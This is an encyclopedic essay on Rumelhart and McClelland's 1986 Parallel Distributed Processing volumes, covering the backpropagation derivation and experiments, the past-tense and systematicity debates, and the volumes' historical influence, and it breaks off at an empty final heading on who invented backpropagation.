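# Parallel Distributed Processing, the 1986 volumes by Rumelhart, McClelland and the PDP Research Group

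## The derivation and experiments of the backpropagation chapter

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP) is a two-volume work by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and the PDP Research Group, which included Geoffrey Hinton. MIT Press published it in 1986. The volumes set out a version of connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units are the best model of thinking. Each unit turns the sum of its weighted inputs into an activation value, and the network learns by changing the weights, which are the strengths of the connections. Hidden units are those that are neither inputs nor outputs of the network.

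A network without hidden units can learn by the delta rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the output error and the input. No such network can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Adding one hidden unit makes XOR possible, but a hidden unit has no given target, so the delta rule has no error to work from. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed how to calculate this error in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the eighth chapter of the first volume. They called their method the generalized delta rule, and it is now usually called backpropagation.

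### From squared error to a weight change

Each unit j adds up its weighted inputs, net_j = Σ_i w_ji o_i, where o_i is the output of unit i and w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j. It then puts the sum through an activation function f, so that o_j = f(net_j). For one training pattern with targets t_j, the error is half the sum of the squared misses over the output units:

E = ½ Σ_j (t_j − o_j)²

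Every setting of the weights has some error, so E can be pictured as the height of a landscape over the space of weights. Gradient descent moves downhill by changing each weight in proportion to −∂E/∂w_ji. A weight affects the error only through the net input of the unit it feeds, and the chain rule therefore splits the derivative in two:

∂E/∂w_ji = (∂E/∂net_j) · (∂net_j/∂w_ji) = (∂E/∂net_j) · o_i

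Write δ_j for −∂E/∂net_j and call it the error signal of unit j. With a learning rate η, the weight change is

Δw_ji = η δ_j o_i

which has exactly the form of the delta rule. What remains is to find δ_j for every unit. A second use of the chain rule gives δ_j = −(∂E/∂o_j) · f′(net_j), where f′ is the slope of the activation function. For an output unit, the definition of E supplies the first factor directly:

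δ_j = (t_j − o_j) f′(net_j)

A hidden unit affects the error only through the units k that it feeds. A small change in o_j changes each net_k by w_kj times as much, and δ_k already measures how the error responds to net_k. Summing over those units gives

δ_j = f′(net_j) Σ_k δ_k w_kj

This last equation is the new part, and it is recursive. The program computes the signals of the output units, then uses them to compute those of the layer below, and so on down to the first hidden layer. The backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. The alternative, changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network to measure the effect on the error, requires a forward pass for every weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in the technical report that became the chapter, also stressed that each unit can compute its part of the gradient from locally available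 information.

The procedure changes the weights after every pattern, so it departs from true gradient descent on the total error, which would add up the changes over all patterns before altering any weight. The departure is negligible when the learning rate is small.

### Activation functions, momentum and starting weights

The derivation needs f′, which rules out the threshold unit of the perceptron, an earlier kind of learning network. That unit jumps from off to on, so its slope is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else, and it has no usable error signal to pass down. A linear unit has a usable slope but gains nothing from hidden layers, since a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, o = 1/(1 + e^(−net)), a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with slope o(1 − o). The slope peaks at 0.25, when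 the output is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero at either end. Weights into units with outputs near 0.5 therefore change most, which they believed made learning more stable. A logistic unit reaches 0 or 1 only with infinite weights, so they typically set targets of 0.1 and 0.9.

Momentum deals with ravines, regions of the error landscape with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps bounce from wall to wall and small ones creep along the floor. The remedy adds a fraction α of the previous weight change to the present one:

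Δw(n+1) = η δ_j o_i + α Δw(n)

Successive weight changes across the ravine have opposite signs and largely cancel, while changes along the floor accumulate. With α = 0.9, the chapter's usual value, steps on a steady slope eventually become ten times as long as they would under the plain rule. Setting α to zero and lowering η led to the same solutions more slowly.

Weights start at small random values to break symmetry. If all weights start equal, the hidden units that feed an output receive identical error signals and change in identical ways, so they remain copies of one another. The network then cannot learn any task that requires those units to compute different things.

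A pass through the smallest possible chain, with one input, one hidden unit and one output, shows how large the quantities involved are. The input is 1, the hidden weight 0.5, the output weight 1.0, the target 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5. The example uses no momentum and no biases, which are adjustable constants added to a unit's net input.

- Forward: the hidden unit has net input 0.5 and output 0.622. The output unit has net input 0.622 and output 0.651. It misses the target by 0.249, and E = 0.0311.
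- Backward: the output signal is 0.249 × 0.651 × 0.349 = 0.0566. The hidden signal is 0.0566 × 1.0 × 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.0133.
- Update: the output weight rises by 0.5 × 0.0566 × 0.622 = 0.0176, and the hidden weight by 0.5 × 0.0133 × 1 = 0.0067.

A second forward pass gives an output of 0.654 and an error of 0.0303, about 2 percent lower than before. The hidden signal is less than a quarter of the output signal, because the slope of a logistic unit never exceeds 0.25. In a long chain with moderate weights, the signal shrinks at every layer.

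### What the networks learned

In the chapter's XOR run, a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from input to output learned the problem in 558 sweeps through the four patterns. The hidden unit came on and turned off the output when neither input was on, and the direct connections turned off the output when both were on. Rumelhart and colleagues ran the problem hundreds of times and reported reaching a local minimum only twice, meaning a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists. Both cases involved a version with two hidden units and no direct connections. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern, such a network answered two patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two, and further training only enlarged the weights. Leonard Hamey later argued in *XOR Has No Local Minima* (1998) that this network's error surface contains no true local minimum.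 On his analysis, the stuck runs had reached a very flat region with a way out.

Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, measured the effect of network size on the same problem. Networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations on average, and those with 32 needed about 120 at the same learning rate. Extra hidden units sped up learning in nearly all of the group's simulations, and they also matter for local minima.

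The parity problem is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. It is hard for a system that relies on similarity, because flipping any single bit changes the answer. A network with four inputs and four hidden units learned it after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. The number of hidden units that came on depended on the number of zeros in the input, not their positions, and weights of alternating sign converted this count into odd or even. In the encoding problem, the network had to pass eight patterns through three hidden units. It found a distinct code for each pattern, using some values of 0.5 where a programmer would probably have used plain binary.

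In the symmetry task, a network learned to decide whether a six-bit string reads the same in both directions. It needed only two hidden units and 1,208 presentations. Weights at mirror positions were equal and opposite, so the inputs from a symmetric string cancelled to zero. On each side of the centre the weights stood in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-strings its own total, so an asymmetric string could not cancel by accident. The solution surprised Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who had not thought of it, or of the one for parity, before the program produced it.

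Results were worse for binary addition. A network needs only two hidden units, one for each carry, to add two two-bit numbers, but about half of the runs with two units got stuck, getting every sum right except 3 + 3, for which they gave 4. The network has to learn the lowest digit first, and in half the runs it did so with the hidden unit whose output could not reach the other one, so the carry was not available for computing the next digit. Adding one hidden unit fixed the problem every time. This is the most informative failure in the chapter because it links the local minimum to a network with no spare capacity.

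The experimenters built part of the solution into the network that learned to tell a T from a C in any position and in four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, and all hidden units had to keep the same weights. To keep them the same, the program added up the weight changes computed for each unit and applied the sum to all of them. Whatever the network learned at one position therefore applied at every other. Different runs, of 5,000 to 10,000 presentations, produced different detectors. One responded to the protruding stem of the T. Another responded to compactness. With this detector, a T switched off 21 hidden units and a C switched off 20, and the output unit used that difference to tell the letters apart.

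The last group of experiments used recurrent networks, in which activity can loop back. Rumelhart and colleagues treated each time step as a separate layer, with the same weights in every layer, and sent the errors back through the layers as before. This requires every unit to keep a record of its past activations, and they conceded that it was not clear how a brain could do this. Their test used 25 sequences such as AD1221, in which the first letter determines the first two digits and the second letter determines the rest. They trained a network with 30 hidden units on 20 sequences, for 260 sweeps, and tested it on the other five. It completed four, and in the fifth a unit that should have passed 0.5 reached 0.48. A second run from new random weights got all five right. A harder version, in which the letters could arrive at varying times, took 60 hidden units and thousands of sweeps through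 136 examples. The network completed most of the 14 new sequences.

### The claim to have answered Minsky and Papert

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what networks without trainable hidden layers can do. They offered only an intuition that extending the work to networks with more layers would be "sterile", and they invited others to test it. They thought someone might find either a powerful convergence theorem or a deep reason why no such theorem could be found. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that they had met this challenge and that Minsky and Papert's pessimism was misplaced.

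The experiments are good evidence against Minsky and Papert's intuition. One procedure, with little adjustment, produced hidden codes for a range of different tasks, including parity, which Minsky and Papert had discussed at length. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not prove a theorem, however, and they concede in the chapter that their results do not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem. The abstract of the 1985 report is worded more carefully, describing local minima as not serious "in this application of gradient descent".

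The tasks were also tiny. XOR has four possible inputs, addition and four-bit parity have 16 each, and six-bit symmetry has 64. In most of the experiments the network was trained on every possible input, so a perfect score showed that it could store the function, but not whether it would have inferred a missing case. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams admitted that on small problems it sometimes would not. The network that recognized a T in a new position could do so because it was built to use the same weights at every position. The chapter's main evidence that a network had learned a rule from examples is therefore the sequence experiments, the first of which used five test items per run.

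Minsky and Papert replied in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988. They held that backpropagation computes a gradient efficiently, but that the learning method built on it is still hill-climbing, with the same old weaknesses. For parity, they multiplied 2,825 passes by 16 patterns to get 45,200 trials for a function of four bits. They argued that nobody could say whether this was a good or bad result without a theory of how the number grows with the size of the problem. The same worry applies to the symmetry network. Its weights have to roughly double with each further pair of positions, so for a 40-bit string the largest would need to be about half a million times the smallest. Papert's less technical essay from the same year, *One AI or Many?*, as reposted by The Daily Papert, retold the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, which works by applying rules to symbols,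 as a fairy tale, with Minsky and himself as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

In an undated online comment posted under his name, Minsky argued more sharply that the 1969 theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, so a new way of searching for weights cannot refute them. He was right, and the 1986 parity network is consistent with the theorem, since it has the required hidden units connected to the whole input. Minsky also conjectured, while admitting that he had no proof, that a loop-free network would need about as many layers as there are points in the image to tell whether a figure is all one piece. This estimate is too high. The number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points, because a network can first mark which neighbouring points join up and then double the length of the paths it has checked every couple of layers. This argument does not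 show whether gradient descent would find the necessary weights.

### Local minima in large networks

A guarantee that training would succeed in every case was never likely. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, from the end of the 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network with only two hidden threshold units and one output. They showed that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. This result concerns the worst case, so training may still be easy on the problems people care about.

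Later work partly explained why the 1986 experiments rarely got stuck in poor local minima. In a 2014 paper on saddle points in high-dimensional optimisation, Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that the error surface must curve upward in every direction at a minimum, which is improbable in a network with many weights unless the error is already low. Most points where the slope is zero and the error is high should therefore be saddles, which slow the descent but leave a way down. Their measurements on small image classifiers were consistent with this. Anna Choromanska and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015), using a model from the physics of disordered magnets. They found that local minima in large networks cluster at nearly the same low error, while small networks have a real chance of ending in a poor one. The model relies on independence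 assumptions that real networks violate, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the mathematics.

The work closest to the addition experiment is Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir's *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018). They trained networks to imitate a target network with the same number of hidden units, and the networks being trained often got stuck in bad minima. Giving them a few more units than the target made such failures far rarer, much as a third hidden unit had done for 3 + 3. For very wide networks, Simon Du and colleagues proved a convergence theorem of the kind Minsky and Papert had asked for. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), they showed that training error goes to zero under certain conditions, though the proof assumes networks far wider than those in use.

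Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues later reported in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) that standard image networks could fit randomly assigned labels. A method that can memorise noise has little trouble with local minima, but fitting the training set is no evidence that a network has learned a rule. The 1986 experiments had left open whether their networks had done so.

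Developers still train the large language models of 2025 and 2026 by gradient descent on backpropagated errors, and they worry mostly about instability during training. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025), a model with about a trillion weights, describes internal scores that grew until they threatened the training run, and a correction that let training continue through 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) without a sudden jump in error. The 1986 advice to make the step size as large as possible without causing oscillation has also needed revision. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient descent on neural networks typically drifts to the edge of oscillation and keeps making progress there.

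Parity is still difficult to learn by gradient descent. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah trained networks on the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. Once the input reached about 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing. The gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is the right one, so following it gives almost no information about the answer. Local minima had little to do with the failure.

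## The dispute over rules and symbols

The two volumes claim that the human mind can behave as if it followed rules without containing any. In 1988 critics attacked this claim on both empirical and theoretical grounds. They criticised in detail the volumes' model of how children learn the English past tense, and they argued that no network of the kind the volumes describe could explain how thought is organised.

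### Past tenses without rules

Young children who have been saying "went" often switch to "goed" or "wented" before returning to "went". In the middle period they also inflect invented words, so a child who has learned to use "rick" for an action will tend to say "ricked". Psychologists took this as strong evidence that the child had acquired a rule. In chapter 18, *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that reproduces the pattern without containing a rule.

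The network had 460 input units for the root of a verb, 460 output units for its past tense, and an adjustable weight between every input and every output. It had no hidden units, so it did not need backpropagation. The program trained it with a coarse form of the delta rule. When an output unit was wrongly off, the program raised the weights to it from all active inputs by one step, and when the unit was wrongly on, the program lowered them by one step.

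Coding the sounds was harder, because a set of units that are on or off doesn't record order. Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples, so that "came" became start-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-end. With 35 distinct sounds there are 42,875 such triples, too many for their computers and too specific for learning to carry over from one verb to another. They therefore made each unit stand for a triple of features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth. Each triple of sounds switched on 16 of these units. They deliberately had it switch on most of the units for similar triples too, which helped the network generalize.

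Training began with ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, each presented ten times. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 less frequent verbs, of which 334 were regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. Accuracy on the common irregular verbs fell as soon as training on the new verbs began and then slowly recovered, following the U-shaped curve seen in children.

A toy network in the same chapter shows why. It had to learn 18 associations, 17 of which followed a general pattern, and it had already learned the one exception. After ten rounds of training, it applied the pattern to the exception too, because nearly all the weight changes favored the pattern. The exception began to shape the weights only when errors on the regular items had become rare, and after 500 rounds the network almost always got the exception right.

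The model's kinds of error, and the order in which they appeared, also roughly matched children's. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the strength of four candidate answers during training, because generating free responses throughout would have taken over three years of computer time. For "give", the candidates were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". For about 20 rounds after the new verbs were added, the two regularized candidates together were stronger than the correct one. Errors like "gived" dominated early, and errors like "gaved" caught up later.

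Finally, Rumelhart and McClelland froze the network's weights and tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It produced over 90 percent of the sound features correctly. In free generation, the correct form was among the stronger responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, and the network also produced "wept" and "clung". It gave no clear response to six verbs, including "jump" and "soak", and some of its answers were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed". They concluded that a child need not discover what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

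In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince praised the model's precise predictions but argued that its central result came from the training schedule. When the vocabulary grew from 10 verbs to 420, the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 percent, and the errors began exactly then. In records of children's speech, Pinker and Prince found that the regular share stayed near 50 percent, with no rise before the errors began. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that their schedule exaggerated the change, but defended it by arguing that children's vocabularies grow explosively. Plurals make this defence hard to sustain. Most common English nouns are regular from the start, so children get no sudden influx of regular nouns, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots". This is the most damaging objection, because the U-shaped curve was the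 model's main evidence and a different schedule would have produced a different curve.

Other objections concerned how the network coded words. "Slit" and "silt" have no triple in common, although they sound alike, while two words of the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* and *albalbal*, have exactly the same triples. The network could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, although no human language forms words by reversal. A later model could drop this coding, but Pinker and Prince thought any network that represents order with an unordered set of features would need something similar.

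Pinker and Prince put the model's failure rate on new regular verbs at 28 percent. That figure is harsh, since it includes at least eight verbs for which the correct form was also among the stronger responses. Their argument about overregularization, which produces errors such as "speaked", is better. They sketched a learner that stores candidate rules, strengthens each one with every example and lets them compete. It would also go through a period of making these errors, so overregularization cannot be used to choose between a network and a system of rules.

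The connectionist reply starts from verbs that are only partly irregular. "Felt" and "kept" change the vowel, but they end in the same sounds as regular past tenses and keep most of the root. In the chapter, these verbs were among those that both the children and the network regularized least. A single network explains this easily, because the weights that add a final *t* or *d* to regular verbs also help with "kept". A theory that stores "kept" in a list and produces "walked" by rule has to explain the resemblance separately. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson compared the connectionist account with Pinker's later theory, which has a rule system and a separate memory for exceptions. Pinker's theory predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that they apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and that damage can disrupt the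 rule alone. The connectionist account predicts the opposite in each case, and McClelland and Patterson argued that the evidence favoured it.

Invented words are a good test because nobody can have memorised their past tenses. Adults add "-ed" to the odd-sounding "ploamph" about as readily as to "plip", whereas the 1986 network depended heavily on similarity to verbs in its training. This difference favours the rule-based account of how people form past tenses. Large networks can also rely on similarity. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J invented adjectives and recorded whether it preferred nouns in "-ity" or "-ness". A rule-based model and a similarity-based model predicted its choices equally well where English usage is regular, but the similarity-based model did much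 better where usage varies. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the past-tense debate, though they credited the 1986 model with moving research on language towards the statistics of what learners hear.

### The argument from systematicity

A better model of verbs would not have answered the objection of principle. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), asked what kind of system a mind must be, and their best-known argument runs as follows:

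1. Thought is systematic. Anyone able to think that John saw Mary is also able to think that Mary saw John.
2. A classical architecture, meaning a system that thinks by applying rules to structured symbols according to their form, explains why. It builds the thought from separate symbols for John, Mary and seeing, and the same symbols and the same rule of combination are enough for the reversed thought.
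3. If a network has no such structured symbols, nothing in its design ensures that it can represent both thoughts or neither, so it does not explain systematicity.
4. If a network does have them, and its operations depend on their structure, it is a classical system that happens to consist of units.
5. Connectionism is therefore either inadequate as a theory of thought or only a theory of how a brain implements a classical system.

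Brian McLaughlin, who later joined Fodor in defending the argument, restated it as a dilemma of this kind in *Systematicity redux* (2009).

The argument also applies to inference. In a classical system, the sentence "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" contains "Mary went to the store" as a part, and a single rule about "and" allows the inference from any such sentence to either of its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this with a network that has one unit for "A and B" and another for "A". Training can make the first unit excite the second, but the link depends on how often the two were active together, and the unit for "A" is not part of the unit for "A and B".

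Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. A classical computer can be given more memory without changing its program, they said, but adding units to a network changes the network. Rumelhart and McClelland had already rejected the premise of an unlimited ability, pointing out that people can barely process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences exceed a speaker's memory and are not evidence about the speaker's knowledge of grammar. The argument from systematicity is harder for connectionists to reject because it doesn't assume an infinite capacity.

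Answering the argument requires explaining systematic behaviour, not just producing it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table that lists all four behaves perfectly. But a table with only three would be just as easy to write, so the table does not explain why every speaker of the language knows all four.

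The second premise is weaker than it looks. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that a classical grammar could let only certain names come first, and so allow a sentence without its reverse. They answer that this grammar would need an extra restriction, whereas the simplest classical grammar is systematic. If so, classical theories have an advantage in simplicity, but systematicity does not follow from symbols alone.

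### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a member of the original PDP group, accepted that systematicity was real and that networks did not have it automatically. He proposed a way to represent structure in patterns of activity. Adding the codes for John and Mary gives the same sum whether John saw Mary or Mary saw John. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), he therefore bound each item, or filler, to its role before adding, by multiplying every number in the filler's code by every number in the role's code.

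Let John be (1,0) and Mary (0,1), and let the role of agent be (1,0) and that of patient (0,1). The product of a filler and a role is a table with two rows and two columns, in which each row belongs to a filler number and each column to a role number. With a semicolon between rows, the two sentences come out as:

John saw Mary: John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

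Mary saw John: Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ patient = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

Multiplying a matrix by a role's code recovers the filler of that role. The agent's code gives the left column, which is (1,0), or John, in the first matrix and (0,1), or Mary, in the second. The patient's code gives the right column, which is Mary in the first matrix and John in the second. The verb would be a third filler with its own role.

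In this example each cell stands for one person in one role, but the method does not require this. If the agent is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient (0.8, −0.6), "John saw Mary" becomes [0.6 0.8; 0.8 −0.6]. John now makes both numbers in the top row non-zero in either role, so no cell stands for John as agent. Multiplying by the agent's code still works. The top row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which is John again. Recovery is exact whenever the role codes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Because the same operation binds any filler to any role, a network built this way can represent both sentences without containing a separate symbol that moves from place to place.

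Fodor and McLaughlin answered in 1990 that Smolensky's network did not explain systematicity. A classical symbol is present whenever an expression containing it is present, as "John" is whenever someone writes "John saw Mary". In Smolensky's network, only the summed pattern is active. They argued that the patterns that went into the sum are a mathematician's way of analysing it, and that patterns that do not occur cannot cause anything. They also held that systematicity must follow from the architecture as a matter of law, whereas a designer can use tensor products to build either a systematic network or an unsystematic one. Hadley, a cognitive scientist who disputed their argument, observed that if it were sound, probably no other existing connectionist system would fare better.

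The point about causes weakens another classical objection, because a tensor product network that contains no classical symbols can't be dismissed as a mere implementation of a classical system. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* likewise used Smolensky's method to argue that networks can account for systematicity without implementing a classical architecture. The components may also have effects, since a later layer of units can carry out the multiplication that recovers John and act on the result. The demand for necessity is harder to meet, because Smolensky chose the binding operation and networks in general don't require it. Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) still maintained that the solution failed.

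### Training a network to be systematic

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried to produce systematic behaviour through training rather than by building it into the network. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, published in *Nature* in 2023, they claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on many miniature languages. Each language had four invented words for coloured discs and three that acted as rules. For example, if "dax" meant a red disc, "dax blicket" might mean three red discs.

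Each training item combined several translated examples and one untranslated query into a single input, and the network had to produce the discs for the query. Its weights stayed fixed during the tests, so it had to work out each new language from the examples. One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, and the query combined it with the rule words. Human volunteers did the same task without the training.

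Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original test's three rules but generated 100 new query strings, and they ran each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 strings right under all assignments, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

The network failed on some strings that closely resembled ones it could handle. In Lake and Baroni's test, it handled "B surround B after B thrice", where B is the word that the examples showed only on its own. It often failed when a familiar colour word, A, replaced the first B. The right answer is then B three times, followed by A, B, A, and the network gave it for 46 percent of the assignments. Although the rules are the same for every colour, success also depended on which colour the examples had shown only on its own, with a rate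 of 62 percent for green but 16 percent for yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. Every rule in Lake and Baroni's training data had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, though less reliably as the number rose, but it could not learn to produce one disc or nine. Outside the range, it could not even copy an answer that was among its examples. Limited memory cannot be the reason, since one disc is easier to remember than three. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules of length four. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, although their training included shorter and longer rules.

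These results undermine the claim that this network even behaves systematically. They do not show how people would do on the new strings, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people. Goodale and Mascarenhas also conclude that current networks without a specially tailored design neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. An experiment on one small network and its variants cannot support so broad a conclusion, especially now that large language models write long programs and proofs.

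Lake contributed to the retest by suggesting to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be to blame. When they shuffled the examples, accuracy on the "surround" string rose from 46 to 64 percent. They took the improvement as a sign of fragility, since order should not matter. Before the retest, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues had argued more broadly in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that people also rely on shortcuts and do not follow rules perfectly, so a good model of the mind should reproduce human errors as well as successes. This is a reasonable standard for a model of behaviour, but it is not the one Fodor and Pylyshyn set.

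### Symbol-like structure in trained networks

Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic systems describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks increasingly describe how it solves it. As evidence, they cite network abilities that once seemed to require symbols. For example, about two thirds of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. They concede that small changes in wording can still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly. If they are right, behaviour alone can no longer show that human minds use symbols, and researchers have to look inside the networks.

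McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) whether tensor products emerge in ordinary networks without anyone designing them in. For each network, they trained a second model, built explicitly from fillers and roles, to imitate its internal patterns. They then replaced the original patterns with the imitations and checked whether the network still gave the same output.

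The imitation largely worked, both in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven language models. In the language models, the team could also edit the patterns. When they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The imitation even worked for words in roles where it had never encountered them, such as "scientist" as a subject. This is strong evidence against a lookup table, which would need a separate entry for "scientist as subject".

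The finding supports both Fodor and Pylyshyn's belief that systematic behaviour depends on structured representations and Smolensky's view that patterns of activity can supply the structure. It also weakens the complaint that tensor products are an arbitrary choice by a designer, since training produced something close to them in several kinds of network. It leaves open whether they had to appear. Griffiths and colleagues point out that symbolic systems helped to generate the text and code that language models learn from. The structure may therefore come from the data as much as from the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an architecture that would make any mind systematic, whatever it had learned from. Experiments on trained language models cannot settle whether children have such an architecture or pick up systematicity from the language around them.

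## What the historical record shows of the influence on deep learning

The usual history of neural networks is mostly wrong that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* ended the field in 1969. It is more accurate in saying that the PDP volumes revived the field in 1986 and that deep learning followed, though the volumes share the credit with much earlier and later work.

### The years around *Perceptrons*

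*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) drew on interviews with many of the people involved and found that most of the groups who could have responded to Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* had left the field before it appeared. Bernard Widrow at Stanford had run into trouble with neural network machines in the mid-1960s and moved on to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966 and turned to robotics with symbolic methods. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, kept working on a room-sized machine called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak, but he could not get the large grants he wanted.

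Marvin Denicoff, who worked at Rosenblatt's main funder, the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. A colleague at Cornell remembered large grants that lasted until the Mansfield Amendment, which tied defence research money to military needs from the 1970 budget onwards. Denicoff and the colleague disagreed about amounts and dates, but neither blamed the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

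The arguments in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* had circulated since the mid-1960s, but the book had its main effect later, by giving funders and supervisors a published reason not to look at neural networks again. In a 1988 study, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stated that it had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert's criticism. In a later article, Olazaran argued that this "official" history grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to legitimise it, and that people rewrote it when neural networks returned. Papert, in a 1988 essay reposted by The Daily Papert, suspected that the fairy-tale version of the history added to the excitement about connectionism. Research on neural networks never stopped altogether. Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and Kunihiko Fukushima all worked on them through the 1970s.

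### What caused the revival

The revival began before 1986. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that settles into stored patterns much as a physical system settles into a state of low energy, and his work helped draw physicists into the field. David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski then built the Boltzmann machine, which adds randomness to such a network and has a learning rule for hidden units. They presented it in 1985 as an answer to Minsky and Papert's challenge. So hidden units could already learn when backpropagation appeared, though the Boltzmann machine was slow.

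Conference attendance roughly indicates the field's growth. About 60 people attended a neural network meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985. Organisers of the next meeting, at Snowbird, Utah, in April 1986, prepared for two and a half times as many and still had to turn people away. A San Diego conference drew 1,500 people in 1987, and its successor drew 2,200 in 1988. The Santa Barbara meeting preceded the volumes, and the Snowbird meeting came six months before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their short paper on backpropagation in *Nature*, so neither publication started the growth, but the steepest growth followed them. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT used a database of papers to estimate that the research community grew from 200 to 1,200 members between 1986 and 1988.

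Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of symbolic AI, reported that the volumes had 6,000 back-orders on the day they went on sale. The psychologist George Miller called the PDP approach the most important revolution in psychology in his day. But of the 700 neural network researchers Rappa and Debackere surveyed in 1990, only about 5 percent came from psychology and cognitive science. A third came from electrical engineering, and most of the rest from physical science and computer science. Most newcomers to the field probably wanted a learning method rather than a theory of the mind.

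In an early demonstration of backpropagation, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units, to read English text aloud. It reached 95 percent accuracy on a training text of 1,024 words and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial rule-based system, did better, but it had taken years to develop and NETtalk had taken a summer. Soon afterwards, DARPA approved $33 million for neural network research. Its deputy director of research called this a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems, and admitted that no theory supported it.

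Papert told Olazaran that he did not believe backpropagation had caused the revival. He said that everybody had known about hill-climbing and that anyone could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s. He was right that the experiments needed little computing power, but the method was not common knowledge. Rosenblatt had written of "back-propagating" errors in 1962 without finding a way to calculate them, and Widrow later admitted that the 1986 technique had never occurred to neural network researchers in the 1960s, largely because they worked with threshold units. Backpropagation was one of several causes of the revival, and engineers adopted it more widely than the others.

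Hopfield and Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the announcement singled out the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine. Hinton and Sejnowski had described the Boltzmann machine in chapter 7 of the first volume. Rumelhart, who died in 2011, was ineligible because the Nobel committees do not make posthumous awards.

### Who invented backpropagation

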